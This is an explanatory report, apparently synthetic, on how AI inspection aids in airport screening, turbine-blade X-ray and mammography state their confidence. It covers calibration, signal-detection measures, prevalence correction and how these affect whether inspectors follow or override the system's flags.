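# How stated AI confidence affects whether inspectors follow or override the system

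## Inspection with an AI aid, and the ways an inspector can use its advice

Visual inspection means examining an item, or an image of it, to decide whether it contains something that should not be there, such as a knife in a cabin bag, a pore in a metal casting or a tumour in a breast. People have long done this by eye, but increasingly, software trained on past images examines the same picture and advises the inspector. The advice often includes a stated confidence, which is a number, word or colour that indicates how sure the system is. The inspector usually makes the final decision, so stated confidence helps or harms inspection mostly by affecting whether the inspector follows or overrides the system.

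### Search, decision and what an aid adds

An inspector first searches an image for anything suspicious and then decides whether what they found is a real defect. Either step can fail. An airport screener, for example, may never look at a knife in a bag, or may look at it and mistake it for a pen. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues (2019), in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, explain that airport screening is hard because targets are rare, some are much easier to see than others, a bag may hold several, and screeners do not know in advance exactly what they are looking for. After each search, the screener decides whether the bag is harmless or needs a second check, usually by hand.

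An aid can support the screener's search or decision. A red frame around one object shows the screener where to look. A message that the bag contains a target, with no location given, informs the decision but leaves the search to the screener.

Some aids still in development would change the job more than that. *Beyond the Checkpoint* reports that CATSA, the Canadian air transport security authority, is running preliminary tests of automatic detection at its own test facility. Officers review only the images that trigger an alarm, so they have no chance to disagree with the system about a bag it has cleared.

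Avio Aero's *AI-assisted Computed Tomography (CT) inspection in production for GE9X turbine blades* (2026) describes an aid in routine use at the company's plant in Cameri, Italy. The plant 3D-prints turbine blades for a large aircraft engine and scans them for internal flaws. Inspectors used to go through all the scan data themselves. Now the AI reviews the scans first and flags possible defects, and certified operators confirm the flags or reject them as false calls. The company reports faster and more consistent reviews but gives no figures.

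Better figures are available for breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to either AI-supported screening or the standard reading by two radiologists. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it. Specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared, was 98.5% in both groups. The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10 and each marked region a score from 1 to 98, according to AJMC's *AI-Supported Mammography Caught More Cancers During Screening* (2026). But the AI also determined whether one or two radiologists would read each examination, so the trial cannot show whether the scores that radiologists saw produced the gain.

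Graded output of this kind is common but not universal. *A conceptual model for interactive visual inspection and labeling* (Oppermann, Diamond and colleagues, 2025), a position paper on factory quality control, describes an AI that labels each sample and stores the label, "ideally" with a confidence score, for people to confirm or override.

### Hits, false alarms and d′

Judging whether an aid helps requires a way to score decisions, which a hypothetical example can show. An inspection station X-rays 10,000 turbine-blade castings, of which 100 are defective. Its AI system flags 90 of the defective castings and 495 of the 9,900 sound ones. These numbers are made up, so nothing calculated from them is an experimental finding.

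Flagging a defective casting is a hit, and failing to flag it is a miss. Flagging a sound casting is a false alarm, and leaving it unflagged is a correct rejection. "Rejection" here means rejecting the idea that a defect is present, so the casting itself passes. The same four terms apply to an inspector's final decisions.

The station's system has a hit rate of 90 out of 100, or 0.90, and a false-alarm rate of 495 out of 9,900, or 0.05. Neither rate means much alone. A system that flagged every casting would have a perfect hit rate. Researchers therefore often combine the two in a measure of sensitivity called d′ (say "d-prime"):

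d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0; 90% of it lies below 1.282, so z(0.90) = 1.282. For the invented system:

d′ = z(0.90) − z(0.05) = 1.282 − (−1.645) ≈ 2.93

A d′ of 0 means that the system flags sound castings as often as defective ones, and larger values mean better separation. By design, the measure excludes any general leaning towards yes or no. Suppose an engineer lowers the station's threshold so that the system flags more readily, and the hit rate rises to 0.95 while the false-alarm rate rises to 0.10. The system now catches five more defects and raises 495 more false alarms, but d′ is still 2.93 because the system is no better at telling sound castings from defective ones.

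Whether that trade is worth making depends on the consequences of the errors. In *Human-Centered Explainability for Industrial Inspection*, Aharari (2026) points out that a missed defect can lead to a safety incident or a recall, whereas flagging too much mainly slows the line.

An aid that raises d′ for one group may do little for another. Chavaillaz and colleagues had 30 certified airport screeners and 30 students look for guns and knives in X-ray images, half of each group with an aid and half without. The students' d′ was 1.15 without the aid and 1.49 with it, while the screeners' was about the same in both conditions, at 2.29 without it and 2.33 with it. This difference in the aid's effect between the groups fell just short of statistical significance. Guns and knives are also fairly easy targets for professionals, so the aid might have helped the screeners more with harder items.

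### Four outcomes of advice

Each call the system makes is right or wrong, and the inspector either follows or overrides it. The inspector uses the advice well by following a right call or overriding a wrong one. Following a wrong call is over-reliance, and overriding a right one is under-reliance.

A call can also be either a defect call, which advises that a defect is present, or a clear call, which advises that there is none. Sometimes the system gives a clear call only by flagging nothing. The table shows what follows in each case, using the invented station's castings as examples.

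| System's call | True state | Castings | Inspector follows | Inspector overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defect call | Defective | 90 | Hit | Miss (under-reliance) |
| Defect call | Sound | 495 | False alarm (over-reliance) | Correct rejection |
| Clear call | Sound | 9,405 | Correct rejection | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| Clear call | Defective | 10 | Miss (over-reliance) | Hit |

An inspector can miss a defective blade either by dismissing a correct flag or by trusting the system when it fails to flag the defect. More trust in the system would prevent the first error but make the second more likely, so a manager cannot tell what to fix from the number of missed defects alone.

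Real inspectors sometimes reject the AI's correct advice and sometimes follow its wrong advice. In *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024) asked 48 workers at a Siemens factory to each check 200 images of circuit boards, 28 of which showed defects. Every worker saw a quality score from 0 (most certainly defective) to 100 (most certainly faultless), and some also saw a heatmap marking the suspect area. Workers who saw only the score followed 93.5% of the AI's correct calls and overruled 86.4% of its wrong ones.

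These workers did worse than the AI would have done alone, although they accepted most of its right calls and rejected most of its wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates on defective and on sound boards, was 88.6%, against 95.6% for the AI. The published rates imply that the AI was wrong on only about 5 of the 200 boards. A typical worker therefore made about 13 errors by overruling 6.5% of the other 195 calls, and less than one by accepting 13.6% of the 5 wrong calls. Under-reliance caused nearly all the errors because the AI made so many more right calls than wrong ones.

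The same researchers gave 113 radiologists in the United States 50 chest X-rays each, with a similar AI score. Those who saw only the score followed 72.4% of the AI's correct calls and overruled 57.7% of its wrong ones. Their balanced accuracy was again a little below the AI's, at 79.1% against 82.2%. They found 90.4% of the images with lung lesions, compared with 71.4% for the AI alone, but also raised many false alarms. Senoner and colleagues attribute this to caution, since missing a lesion is worse than suspecting one that is not there. All participants in both experiments saw the score, so the results show how people use scored advice but not what effect the score itself had.

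It is sometimes hard to tell which of the four outcomes has occurred. Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, replayed the records of about 45,600 British women with an AI in place of the second human reader. Pairs of readers then arbitrated every disagreement between the human and the AI at one screening centre, and every recall at the other. Specificity was 88.2% before arbitration, counting a recall by either the human or the AI, and 96.8% afterwards, because the readers rejected many false alarms. They also overruled 93 of the AI's recalls of women who had cancer or were found to have it within about three years.

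Misplaced AI marks may explain some of those 93 cases, which otherwise look like plain under-reliance. Experts had marked the cancer's location for 84 of the women, and in 36 of these the AI had not marked the cancer correctly. A reader who looked at the AI's mark and saw nothing wrong there could dismiss the flag even though the AI was right to flag the woman.

*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Lip and colleagues, 2026) describes a Scottish service in which the AI flagged 1,345 women whom routine reading had not recalled. Reviewers recalled 55 of them, and 11 of those 55 had cancer. The reviewers overrode the other 1,290 flags, probably correctly in most cases, but the three-year follow-up that would reveal later cancers is still to come.

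### Two meanings of reliance

The word "reliance" has two meanings in this literature, and numbers from one tradition do not transfer to the other.

The narrow meaning of reliance comes from research on alarms. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes compliance, which is acting when the alarm sounds, from reliance, which is holding back from action as long as it stays silent. Chavaillaz and colleagues measured compliance as the share of the aid's "target" messages after which the participant also declared a target, and reliance as the share of its "no target" messages after which the participant passed the bag. Screeners had a compliance rate of 76% and a reliance rate of 96%, compared with 58% and 88% for the students.

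Research on AI advice uses "reliance" more broadly. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experimental studies, treats reliance as following the AI's advice, whatever it is. Reliance is appropriate when people can tell right advice from wrong and act on the difference. From here on, this report uses "reliance" in the broad sense of letting the system's call decide one's own. "Compliance" keeps its narrow meaning of acting on a defect call.

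A high rate of agreeing with the AI or switching to its answer does not show that people are using the advice well, because neither rate takes account of whether the AI was right. Eight of the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed reported how often people agreed with the AI, and eight reported how often people switched to its answer. People may also agree with the AI without being influenced by it, because two competent judges of the same image will often reach the same answer independently. This may partly explain why the screeners in the baggage experiment agreed with the aid more than the students did but gained less from it.

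When defects are rare, agreement is almost useless as a measure. At the invented station, the system clears 9,415 castings and flags 585. An inspector who passes every casting without looking agrees with the system 94% of the time and misses all 100 defects, while an inspector who makes no mistakes agrees with it 95% of the time. Compliance is no better a measure. The perfect inspector confirms only 90 of the 585 flags, a compliance rate of 15%, which a supervisor might mistake for stubborn distrust of the system.

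### The station's flags, sorted by confidence

So far the station's 585 flags all look alike to the inspector, although fewer than one in six marks a real defect. Now suppose the system also states whether its confidence in each flag is high or low. The figures are again illustrative.

| System's output | Castings | Defective | Sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence flag | 115 | 70 | 45 |
| Low-confidence flag | 470 | 20 | 450 |
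| No flag | 9,415 | 10 | 9,405 |

About three in five flags labelled high-confidence are correct, compared with about one in 23 labelled low-confidence. An inspector could use this difference to look most closely where a defect is most likely, while still checking every flag properly.

An inspector could also use the confidence label instead of examining the castings. Rejecting every casting flagged with high confidence and passing every one flagged with low confidence would cut false alarms from 495 to 45, but it would release 20 defective blades that had been flagged, on top of the 10 the system missed. Those 10 are among the unflagged castings, where the labels don't help, and an inspector absorbed in sorting flags may be less likely to find them.

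Whoever sets up the station's screen has to choose between showing the inspector 585 identical flags and showing 585 labelled ones. Do the labels improve the inspector's decisions?

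## Establishing what the stated confidence means and whether it is correct

A confidence label can improve an inspector's decision only if the inspector knows what it refers to and the label is correct. A "95%" beside a flagged casting might mean that the system is right about 95% of all castings, that it catches 95% of defects, or that this casting has a 95% chance of being defective. These three numbers can differ greatly when defects are rare.

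### What a percentage on the screen could refer to

The values in this table come from the invented station's 10,000 castings, so they are illustrations.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value at the station |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | Share of all calls that are right | 95% |
| Hit rate | Share of defective castings that the system flags | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | Share of flagged castings that are defective | 15% |
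| Negative predictive value | Share of unflagged castings that are sound | 99.9% |
| Probability that this casting is defective | Share of defective castings among those with the same output | 61% for a high-confidence flag, 4% for a low-confidence flag, 0.1% for no flag |
| Raw score | The network's own output for this casting, from 0 to 1 | No fixed meaning until someone compares scores with outcomes |

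Overall accuracy is as poor a guide as agreement when defects are rare, because a system that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate at the station.

People easily mistake the hit rate for the predictive value. *Not all information is equal* (Du, Huang and Yang, 2019) gives the example of an airport aid that sounds an alarm for 95% of threats and stays silent for 95% of harmless bags. If 1% of bags contain a threat, then 10,000 bags produce 95 true alarms and 495 false ones, so only 16% of alarms are real. An officer who hears that the aid is "95% accurate" and assumes that an alarm is 95% likely to be real overestimates the chance of a threat about sixfold.

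A predictive value is an average over all flags, so the station's 15% is far too low for high-confidence flags and far too high for low-confidence ones. A probability for the particular casting is more useful, provided the screen makes clear which outcome it refers to. "90% confident" on a clear call implies a 10% chance of a defect, which would be nearly a hundred times the usual rate among the station's unflagged castings.

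### Two experiments on which number to show

In one experiment, pilots performed better when a decision aid updated its stated confidence than when they knew only its overall reliability. *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids* (McGuirl and Sarter, 2006) reports that 30 instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion simulator, with a neural-network aid that helped them detect and handle ice on the aircraft. Fifteen pilots knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other 15 also saw continually updated information about its confidence. The pilots with updated confidence had significantly fewer ice-related stalls and estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it did not work.

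A pilot who responds wrongly to ice in flight soon notices the aircraft behaving badly and can try something else, and some of the benefit may have come from such recoveries. An inspector who passes a defective casting usually cannot correct the mistake and may never hear about it.

The experiment by Du and colleagues at the University of Michigan resembled inspection more closely. Sixty students used a joystick to keep a drifting circle at the centre of a screen while also watching for people in photographs from simulated drones. They could see only one task at a time. When an automatic detector called out "Danger", a student could report a threat at once or first switch screens to check the photographs. Three in ten trials contained a threat.

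One group of students knew the detector's overall success rate, another knew its two predictive values, and the remaining group knew its hit and correct-rejection rates. Every student worked through 50 trials with a weaker detector and 50 with a stronger one. These are the results for the weaker detector:

| Information given | Figures given | Silences accepted without checking | Detection accuracy | Combined score per trial (maximum 15) |
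|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall success rate | 74% | 47% | 84.1% | 10.58 |
| Predictive values | 54% for alerts, 92% for silences | 84% | 86.0% | 10.97 |
| Hit and correct-rejection rates | 87% and 69% | 38% | 85.1% | 9.93 |

Students who knew the predictive values were much more willing to leave the photographs unchecked when the detector gave no alert. The kind of information students had did not significantly affect their trust in the detector, how often they acted on an alert without checking, or how accurately they detected threats. Knowing the predictive values helped in the joystick task, where students who knew the hit and correct-rejection rates did worst because they kept switching away to check the photographs.

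The predictive values therefore helped students decide where to spend their attention but did not make them better at finding threats. An inspector with only one task might gain less. The values stayed the same within each block of trials, so they could not help students choose which alerts to check. Du and colleagues consider checking about 8% of silences ideal when 92% are correct, but students could not know which 8% to check. The combined scores are better evidence that the predictive values helped.

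Even case-by-case information does not always help. Du and colleagues describe an experiment by Fletcher and colleagues (2017) in which people looked for targets in simulated sonar returns. Rings on the display showed how likely a target was, but people did not get better at telling targets from noise.

### How a network produces a score

Most inspection systems with stated confidence get it from a neural network, a program that engineers train on labelled images. The network ends in one raw output, or logit, for each possible answer. A logit can be any number. A formula called softmax then converts the logits into positive scores that add up to 1. With two possible answers, the score for a defect is

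score = e^(z_defect) / (e^(z_defect) + e^(z_sound))

where each z is a logit. If a casting has made-up logits of 4 for "defect" and 0 for "sound", the score is 54.6 / 55.6, or 0.98. This looks like a probability, but nothing in the formula ensures that 98% of castings with that score are defective.

Training often pushes the scores too high. The training algorithm adjusts the network to reduce a penalty called the negative log-likelihood, which for each image is −ln(score given to the correct answer). The penalty is 0.51 when the correct answer scores 0.60, and 0.02 when it scores 0.98. Even after the network classifies nearly all its training images correctly, the algorithm can reduce the penalty further by moving the scores closer to 1. The network then gives similarly extreme scores to new images, on which it makes more mistakes.

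Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, proposed this explanation after comparing older and newer networks on standard sets of photographs. Calibration error grew as they made networks deeper or wider. In one training run, the error rate on new images fell from 29% to 27% while the log-likelihood penalty on those images rose, so the network became more accurate but less well calibrated. They did not claim to have proved the cause.

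Overconfidence is common, but engineers cannot assume it. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) found that newer networks tended to be underconfident on ImageNet, a large collection of web photographs. This pattern did not hold for four sets of medical images, where calibration depended more on the network's design than on its generation.

A factory example suggests that underconfidence also causes problems. *RobustDefect-LLM* (2026) describes a surface-defect classifier that sends an image to a person when its confidence is below 0.90. It sent 237 of 270 test images (88%) for human review. Many of the classifier's answers with confidence between 0.60 and 0.90 were correct, so the low scores probably created needless work.

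### Checking calibration and discrimination

To check calibration, an engineer needs a set of calls with known outcomes. The engineer sorts them into bins by stated confidence and calculates the share of correct calls in each bin. A reliability diagram plots that share against the stated confidence. For a perfectly calibrated system, the points lie on the diagonal, meaning that 80% of the calls made with 80% confidence are right. Points fall below the diagonal when the system is overconfident and above it when the system is underconfident.

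The expected calibration error, or ECE, condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / n) × |share right in bin b − average stated confidence in bin b|

Here n_b is the number of calls in bin b and n is the total number of calls. An ECE of 0.10 means that stated confidence differs from the share of correct calls by 10 percentage points on average, weighted by the number of calls in each bin. Guo and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.165 for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and 0.049 for a much older and smaller network on the same task.

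Stated confidence can have a low ECE without being useful. Suppose the invented station's screen showed "15%" on all 585 flags. About 15% of those flags are correct, so the label would be almost perfectly calibrated, but it would give the inspector no reason to look harder at one flag than at another.

The constant label does not discriminate between right and wrong calls. Researchers often measure discrimination with the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. For stated confidence, it is the chance that a randomly chosen right call has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence carries no information about which calls are right, and 1 means that every right call has higher confidence than every wrong one. The station's high and low labels give an AUROC of 0.84 among its flags, while the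 constant "15%" gives 0.5.

A model can also have good discrimination but poor calibration. *Beyond CLIP* (Megahed and Chen, 2026) tested several models on images from five manufacturing tasks, including finding flaws on metal pans. CLIP, a general-purpose model that compares images with one another or with text, gave almost every defective pan a higher defect score than every sound one, with an AUROC of 0.999. (AUROC here compares defective with sound items, instead of right with wrong calls.) Yet its ECE was 0.29 after an attempt at calibration, and at a threshold of 50% it flagged only 11 of the 39 defective pans. A different threshold would have caught nearly all the defects, but an inspector who read the scores as probabilities would have passed most of the defective pans.

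### Confidence that a model states in words

Some newer systems use a vision-language model, which takes an image and a written question and replies in text. A user can ask it to include a confidence from 0 to 100. The model generates this number the same way it generates the rest of its reply, so the number is not a softmax score for the answer. It may also hardly vary from one answer to the next.

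In *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) found that the stated confidence of MedGemma, a medical model from Google, hardly varied. They asked it to identify the tissue in about 17,000 small images of bowel samples. On the larger of two image sets, it gave the same confidence for 96% of images, and its AUROC on the two sets was 0.50 and 0.53. Gemma 3, the general-purpose model from which Google made MedGemma, used nine confidence values and had an AUROC of 0.70. Both models identified fewer than half the tissues correctly, so neither is a realistic aid for this task.

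The wording of the prompt made a large difference. With one restructured prompt, MedGemma's stated confidence became about as useful as Gemma 3's for choosing which images to send to a specialist. Sinhal and colleagues had chosen the original prompt for its accuracy, without looking at the confidence it produced. Changing the prompt at an inspection station therefore requires checking the confidence again, even if accuracy stays the same.

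More accurate models do not necessarily state more reliable confidence either. *Confident but Unreliable* (Sabbaghziarani, Abavisani and Plis, 2026) tested six vision-language models on multiple-choice questions about brain scans, such as whether a tumour was visible. The models' average stated confidence on their wrong answers ranged from 82% to 97%. Gemma 4 12B, the most accurate of the six, had the highest average.

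All six were fairly small models, and the strongest models of mid-2026 did better on a different task. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) found that most of the models it tested in June 2026 were overconfident, by up to 29 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested in July, had an average confidence within 0.1 points of its accuracy. Matching averages do not establish calibration, because overconfidence on some images can cancel underconfidence on others. Confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better in the July models than in the June models, but still only modestly.

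A model's internal probabilities sometimes contain information that its stated confidence lacks. *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So* (Ferdous, 2026) compared the two in Qwen2-VL-2B, a small open model, on photographs of food. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in all 19 conditions, which ranged from clean to badly degraded photographs. On heavily pixelated images, stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUROC 0.50), while the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer distinguished them well (AUROC 0.95). The model made only about eight errors in that condition, so the exact values are uncertain, but most other conditions showed a similar gap. An engineer with access to those probabilities could calibrate them and display them instead of the stated confidence.

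Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. *Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model during training when its stated confidence matches an outside assessment of its report. The method can attach confidence to a whole report or to each sentence, so that a radiologist can see which statements need checking. But in *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that stated confidence in the models they tested depended little on the reasoning that led to the answer, and that calibration training could weaken the connection further. A model could correct itself repeatedly, reach a wrong answer and still report high confidence.

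### Temperature scaling and Platt scaling

If a network's scores discriminate well but are too extreme, a simple adjustment may be enough. Temperature scaling divides every logit by the same number, T, before the softmax step. Guo and colleagues describe a procedure that amounts to the following:

1. Leave the trained network unchanged and run it on labelled images that it did not see during training.
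2. Save the logits for each image.
3. Find the value of T that gives the lowest average log-likelihood penalty on those images.
4. Divide the logits of every new image by that T, then apply softmax as before.

For the casting with logits of 4 and 0, a T of 2 changes the logits to 2 and 0 and lowers the score from 0.98 to 0.88. This correction would be right if 88% of castings with the original logits were defective. A T above 1 makes scores less extreme, and a T below 1 makes them more extreme, which can correct underconfidence.

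The adjustment never changes which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same. With only two possible answers, it also leaves the order of castings by defect score unchanged, so it cannot improve discrimination. But it reduced the ECE of Guo and colleagues' 110-layer network from 0.165 to 0.013. Hekler and colleagues found that it also worked on newer, underconfident networks. It reduced the ECE of one, ConvNeXt, from 0.094 to 0.016 on ImageNet.

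Platt scaling, an older method, can also shift all the scores in one direction. It uses the log-odds of the score, ln(score / (1 − score)), and calculates

calibrated probability = σ(a + b × log-odds of the score)

where σ converts log-odds back into a probability. The slope b stretches or compresses the scores, much as T does, and a shifts them towards "defect" or towards "sound".

Megahed and Chen applied Platt scaling, a calibration method, to CLIP and to two newer models, Jev and Clef-Flash, which assign probabilities to answers that the user defines. They evaluated the results with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting a defect as 1 and a sound item as 0. Calibration improved the Brier score in 13 of 15 combinations of model and task.

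The metal pans were the hardest case because only ten images of each class were available outside the test set. Megahed and Chen had no separate images for calibrating CLIP, so they reused its reference images. CLIP's accuracy fell from 91% before calibration to 64% after. Jev classified all 78 test pans correctly, but its calibrated confidence was still about 20 points too low on average. Ten examples per class are too few to rule out a badly fitted calibration, which can be worse than no calibration.

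Half the items in each of Megahed and Chen's test and calibration sets were defective, so their probabilities apply to a production line where half the items are defective.

### Correcting for the real prevalence

The invented station shows what happens when such probabilities are used on a normal production line. Its system gives a high-confidence flag to 70 of 100 defective castings and to 45 of 9,900 sound ones. Suppose engineers calibrated it on equal numbers of each, say 9,900. At the same rates, 6,930 defective castings and 45 sound ones would receive high-confidence flags, so the system would correctly state a 99% probability of a defect for those flags. Low-confidence flags would go to 1,980 defective castings and 450 sound ones, so it would state 81%.

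On the real line, only 1% of castings are defective. For every 99 sound castings there is one defective casting, where the calibration set had 99. The odds that a flagged casting is defective are therefore 99 times smaller. In general,

corrected odds = stated odds × (real odds of a defect / odds of a defect in the calibration set)

The real odds are 1 to 99 and the odds in the calibration set were 1 to 1, so the station must multiply the odds implied by the stated confidence by 1/99. The corrected probability is the resulting odds divided by one plus those odds.

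| System's output | Stated probability of a defect | Stated odds | Odds × 1/99 | Correct probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-confidence flag | 99% | 154 | 1.56 | 61% |
| Low-confidence flag | 81% | 4.4 | 0.044 | 4% |
| No flag | 10% | 0.105 | 0.0011 | 0.1% |

Without the correction, the calibration error over the station's 585 flags is

(115/585) × |0.99 − 0.61| + (470/585) × |0.81 − 0.04| ≈ 0.69

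An inspector who believed the 81% and rejected every casting with a low-confidence flag would scrap 450 sound castings to catch 20 defective ones. The correction leaves the AUROC among the flags at 0.84, because high-confidence flags are still more likely to be right than low-confidence ones.

A supplier could report a much lower ECE for the same system by including the castings it does not flag. The system is about 90% confident that these castings are sound, and it is right about 99.9% of them. Because they make up 94% of the 10,000 castings, the overall ECE is only about 0.13. Buyers should therefore ask for the calibration error of the defect calls separately, at a stated defect prevalence.

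Temperature scaling cannot correct this kind of error. Raising T moves a probability towards 50% but never past it, and the station's low-confidence flags have to move from 81% to 4%. Platt scaling can correct it because it also adds a constant to the log-odds. Here, subtracting ln(99), about 4.6, from the log-odds is the same as multiplying the odds by 1/99.

*Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025) found the same problem in medical imaging. Across 30 classification tasks, ignoring a change in prevalence could severely damage calibration and the choice of decision threshold. The paper proposes estimating the new prevalence from the data and adjusting the classifier, without labelling any new images.

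A simple way to estimate prevalence is to work back from the share of castings flagged. The station's system flags 90% of defective castings and 5% of sound ones, so at 1% prevalence it flags 5.85% of all castings. If a bad batch of metal raised prevalence to 5%, the system would flag 9.25%. The correct probability of a defect would then be 89% for a high-confidence flag and 19% for a low-confidence one, although the flags would look the same on the screen as before.

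This estimate, like the odds correction, assumes that defective and sound castings still look as they did during calibration. Dirt on the X-ray detector could also raise the share of flagged castings to 9.25% by causing more false alarms. The estimate would then rise as if there were more defects, which would raise the stated confidence when it should fall.

### Why calibration is hardest to verify where it matters most

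To verify a stated probability, someone has to find out which castings are defective, and this is slow when defects are rare. After 10,000 castings, the invented station has 115 high-confidence flags, of which 70 are correct. With so few cases, the true rate of correct flags could plausibly be anywhere from about 52% to 70%.

Clear calls are even harder to verify, although a wrong one can put a defective blade into an engine. Suppose ten of the station's 9,415 unflagged castings are defective, and an engineer cuts open 500 of the 9,415. There is a 58% chance that the engineer will find no defective castings. That result would still be compatible with a defect rate of up to about 0.6%, or about 56 missed defects.

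Real factories have the same shortage. Megahed and Chen had 25 calibration images per class for three of their tasks, but only 17 for missing staples on car pipes because they had few images of the defect. In medicine, it can also take years to learn whether a flag was correct, as with the 1,290 flags that reviewers overrode in the Scottish breast-screening service.

Calibration can also differ between types of defect, and an overall figure can hide the difference. If 95 of the station's 100 defects were pores and five were cracks, the system could be well calibrated overall and still confidently clear most cracked castings. A new type of defect would not appear in the calibration set at all, and a network's confidence does not reliably fall when an input is unfamiliar. *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) cites work that attributes overconfident predictions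 on inputs far from the training data to the rectified linear unit, a common building block of neural networks.

Changes in imaging can break calibration even when the castings stay the same. When Ferdous made photographs very dark, Qwen2-VL-2B's accuracy fell from 99% to 22%, but its average stated confidence stayed at 87%. Temperature scaling fitted on clean photographs made calibration worse on the dark ones, raising the ECE from 0.65 to 0.76. Similarly, Hekler and colleagues found that recalibrating ordinary image classifiers helped on clean or slightly degraded images but could make the scores less accurate on severely degraded ones.

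Megahed and Chen's factory images came from fairly stable conditions, and the researchers do not know how well their probabilities would hold up if the lighting or equipment changed. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) proposes tracking calibration over time to detect such changes in image classification. Tracking can reveal a change only as fast as confirmed outcomes arrive, and at the invented station a fault that affected only cracks might go unnoticed for tens of thousands of castings.

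Testing the image itself is a faster safeguard. Ferdous recommends checking image quality before the image reaches the model, because a rule that sent only low-confidence answers to a person would have let the dark photographs pass without human review. At the station, technicians could X-ray a reference casting with known flaws at the start of each shift. If the image or the system's scores had changed, they could hide the confidence labels until someone found out why.

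## Choosing the form in which confidence is shown

Suppose the engineers at the hypothetical station have confirmed that 61% of high-confidence flags and 4% of low-confidence flags mark real defects. They still have to decide what the inspector sees. The screen could show the same plain flag on all 585 castings, or add a percentage, a word or a colour.

### What a plain flag leaves out

With a plain flag, the inspector knows only the 15% average for all flags, because a yes/no signal doesn't show whether the system's confidence is high or low.

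The loss matters most when the inspector and the system disagree. Suppose an inspector working alone would reject 80% of defective castings and 10% of sound ones, and makes errors that are unrelated to the system's. These figures are illustrations, like everything else at the station. The chance that a flagged casting is defective then depends on both judgements:

| What the screen shows | Chance of a defect if the casting looks defective to the inspector | Chance of a defect if it looks sound |
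|---|---|---|
| Plain flag | 59% | 4% |
| High-confidence flag | 93% | 26% |
| Low-confidence flag | 26% | 1% |

An inspector who sees nothing wrong in a casting with a plain flag can pass it and be right 96% of the time. But when the flag is high-confidence, about a quarter of the castings that look sound are defective.

Now suppose the station sends a casting for a second, slower scan whenever the chance of a defect is above 20%. With plain flags, the inspector would send only the flagged castings that also look defective, a total of 72 defective castings and about 50 sound ones. With graded flags, the inspector would send every high-confidence casting, plus the low-confidence ones that look defective, a total of 86 defective castings and 90 sound ones. The station would catch 14 more defects for about 54 more scans, but only if the inspector follows high-confidence flags even when the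 casting looks fine.

### The best a person and an aid could do together

Researchers have a benchmark for how well two judges, here the inspector and the system, could do by combining their evidence perfectly. It assumes that each judge arrives at one number per casting, higher for more suspicious castings. Each judge's numbers form one bell curve for sound castings and another for defective ones, and d′ is the distance between the two peaks in standard deviations.

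The best way to combine the numbers, x₁ and x₂, is to weight each by its judge's d′:

combined evidence = d′₁x₁ + d′₂x₂

On this combined scale, the peaks for sound and defective castings are d′₁² + d′₂² apart. If the two judges' errors are independent, the standard deviation is √(d′₁² + d′₂²). Dividing the distance by the standard deviation gives

ideal d′ = √(d′₁² + d′₂²)

The station's inspector has 80% hits and 10% false alarms, which gives a d′ of 0.84 + 1.28 = 2.12. The system's d′ is 2.93, so the ideal d′ for the pair is √(2.93² + 2.12²), or about 3.6.

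A yes/no aid lowers the ceiling. Munoz Gomez Andrade, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Leaving money on the table*, compared people's performance with the best that such an aid allows. Their *Online Supplement 1* includes an approximation by Meyer and Kuchar, which assumes that the aid's threshold is the best one for the pair:

best d′ with a yes/no aid ≈ √(d′₁² + d′₂² − 0.3 d′₁d′₂)

For the station this comes to about 3.35. At a constant 10% false-alarm rate, the inspector alone would miss 20 of the 100 defects and the system alone would miss five. Together they would miss about two if the inspector used yes/no flags perfectly, or about one if the inspector used graded evidence perfectly. Most of the possible improvement therefore comes from having an aid at all, and grading adds at most about 0.27 to d′.

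The ideal demands that the inspector have the system's evidence in full detail, use all of it, and weight the two numbers exactly. The station's two confidence bands carry less detail, so the highest d′ possible with its labels is somewhere between 3.35 and 3.6. Exact weighting matters less, because adding the two numbers with equal weights would still give a d′ of about 3.57.

The other assumption is that the inspector's evidence is independent of the system's. Both work from the same X-ray, and a pore behind thick metal is hard for both to detect. If their evidence had a correlation of 0.5 among castings of the same kind, the ideal would fall to about 3.0, barely better than the system alone.

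### Experiments that favour graded marks

Three laboratory experiments on visual search, each with 12 to 15 people, found that graded marks helped more than binary ones. People looked at six patches of coloured dots, picked the patch most likely to be a target and rated how sure they were that it was one. Targets leaned towards red and the other patches towards blue-green, but the colours overlapped. A simulated aid had separate evidence about each patch, which was as informative as the visible colour (d′ was 2.5 for both).

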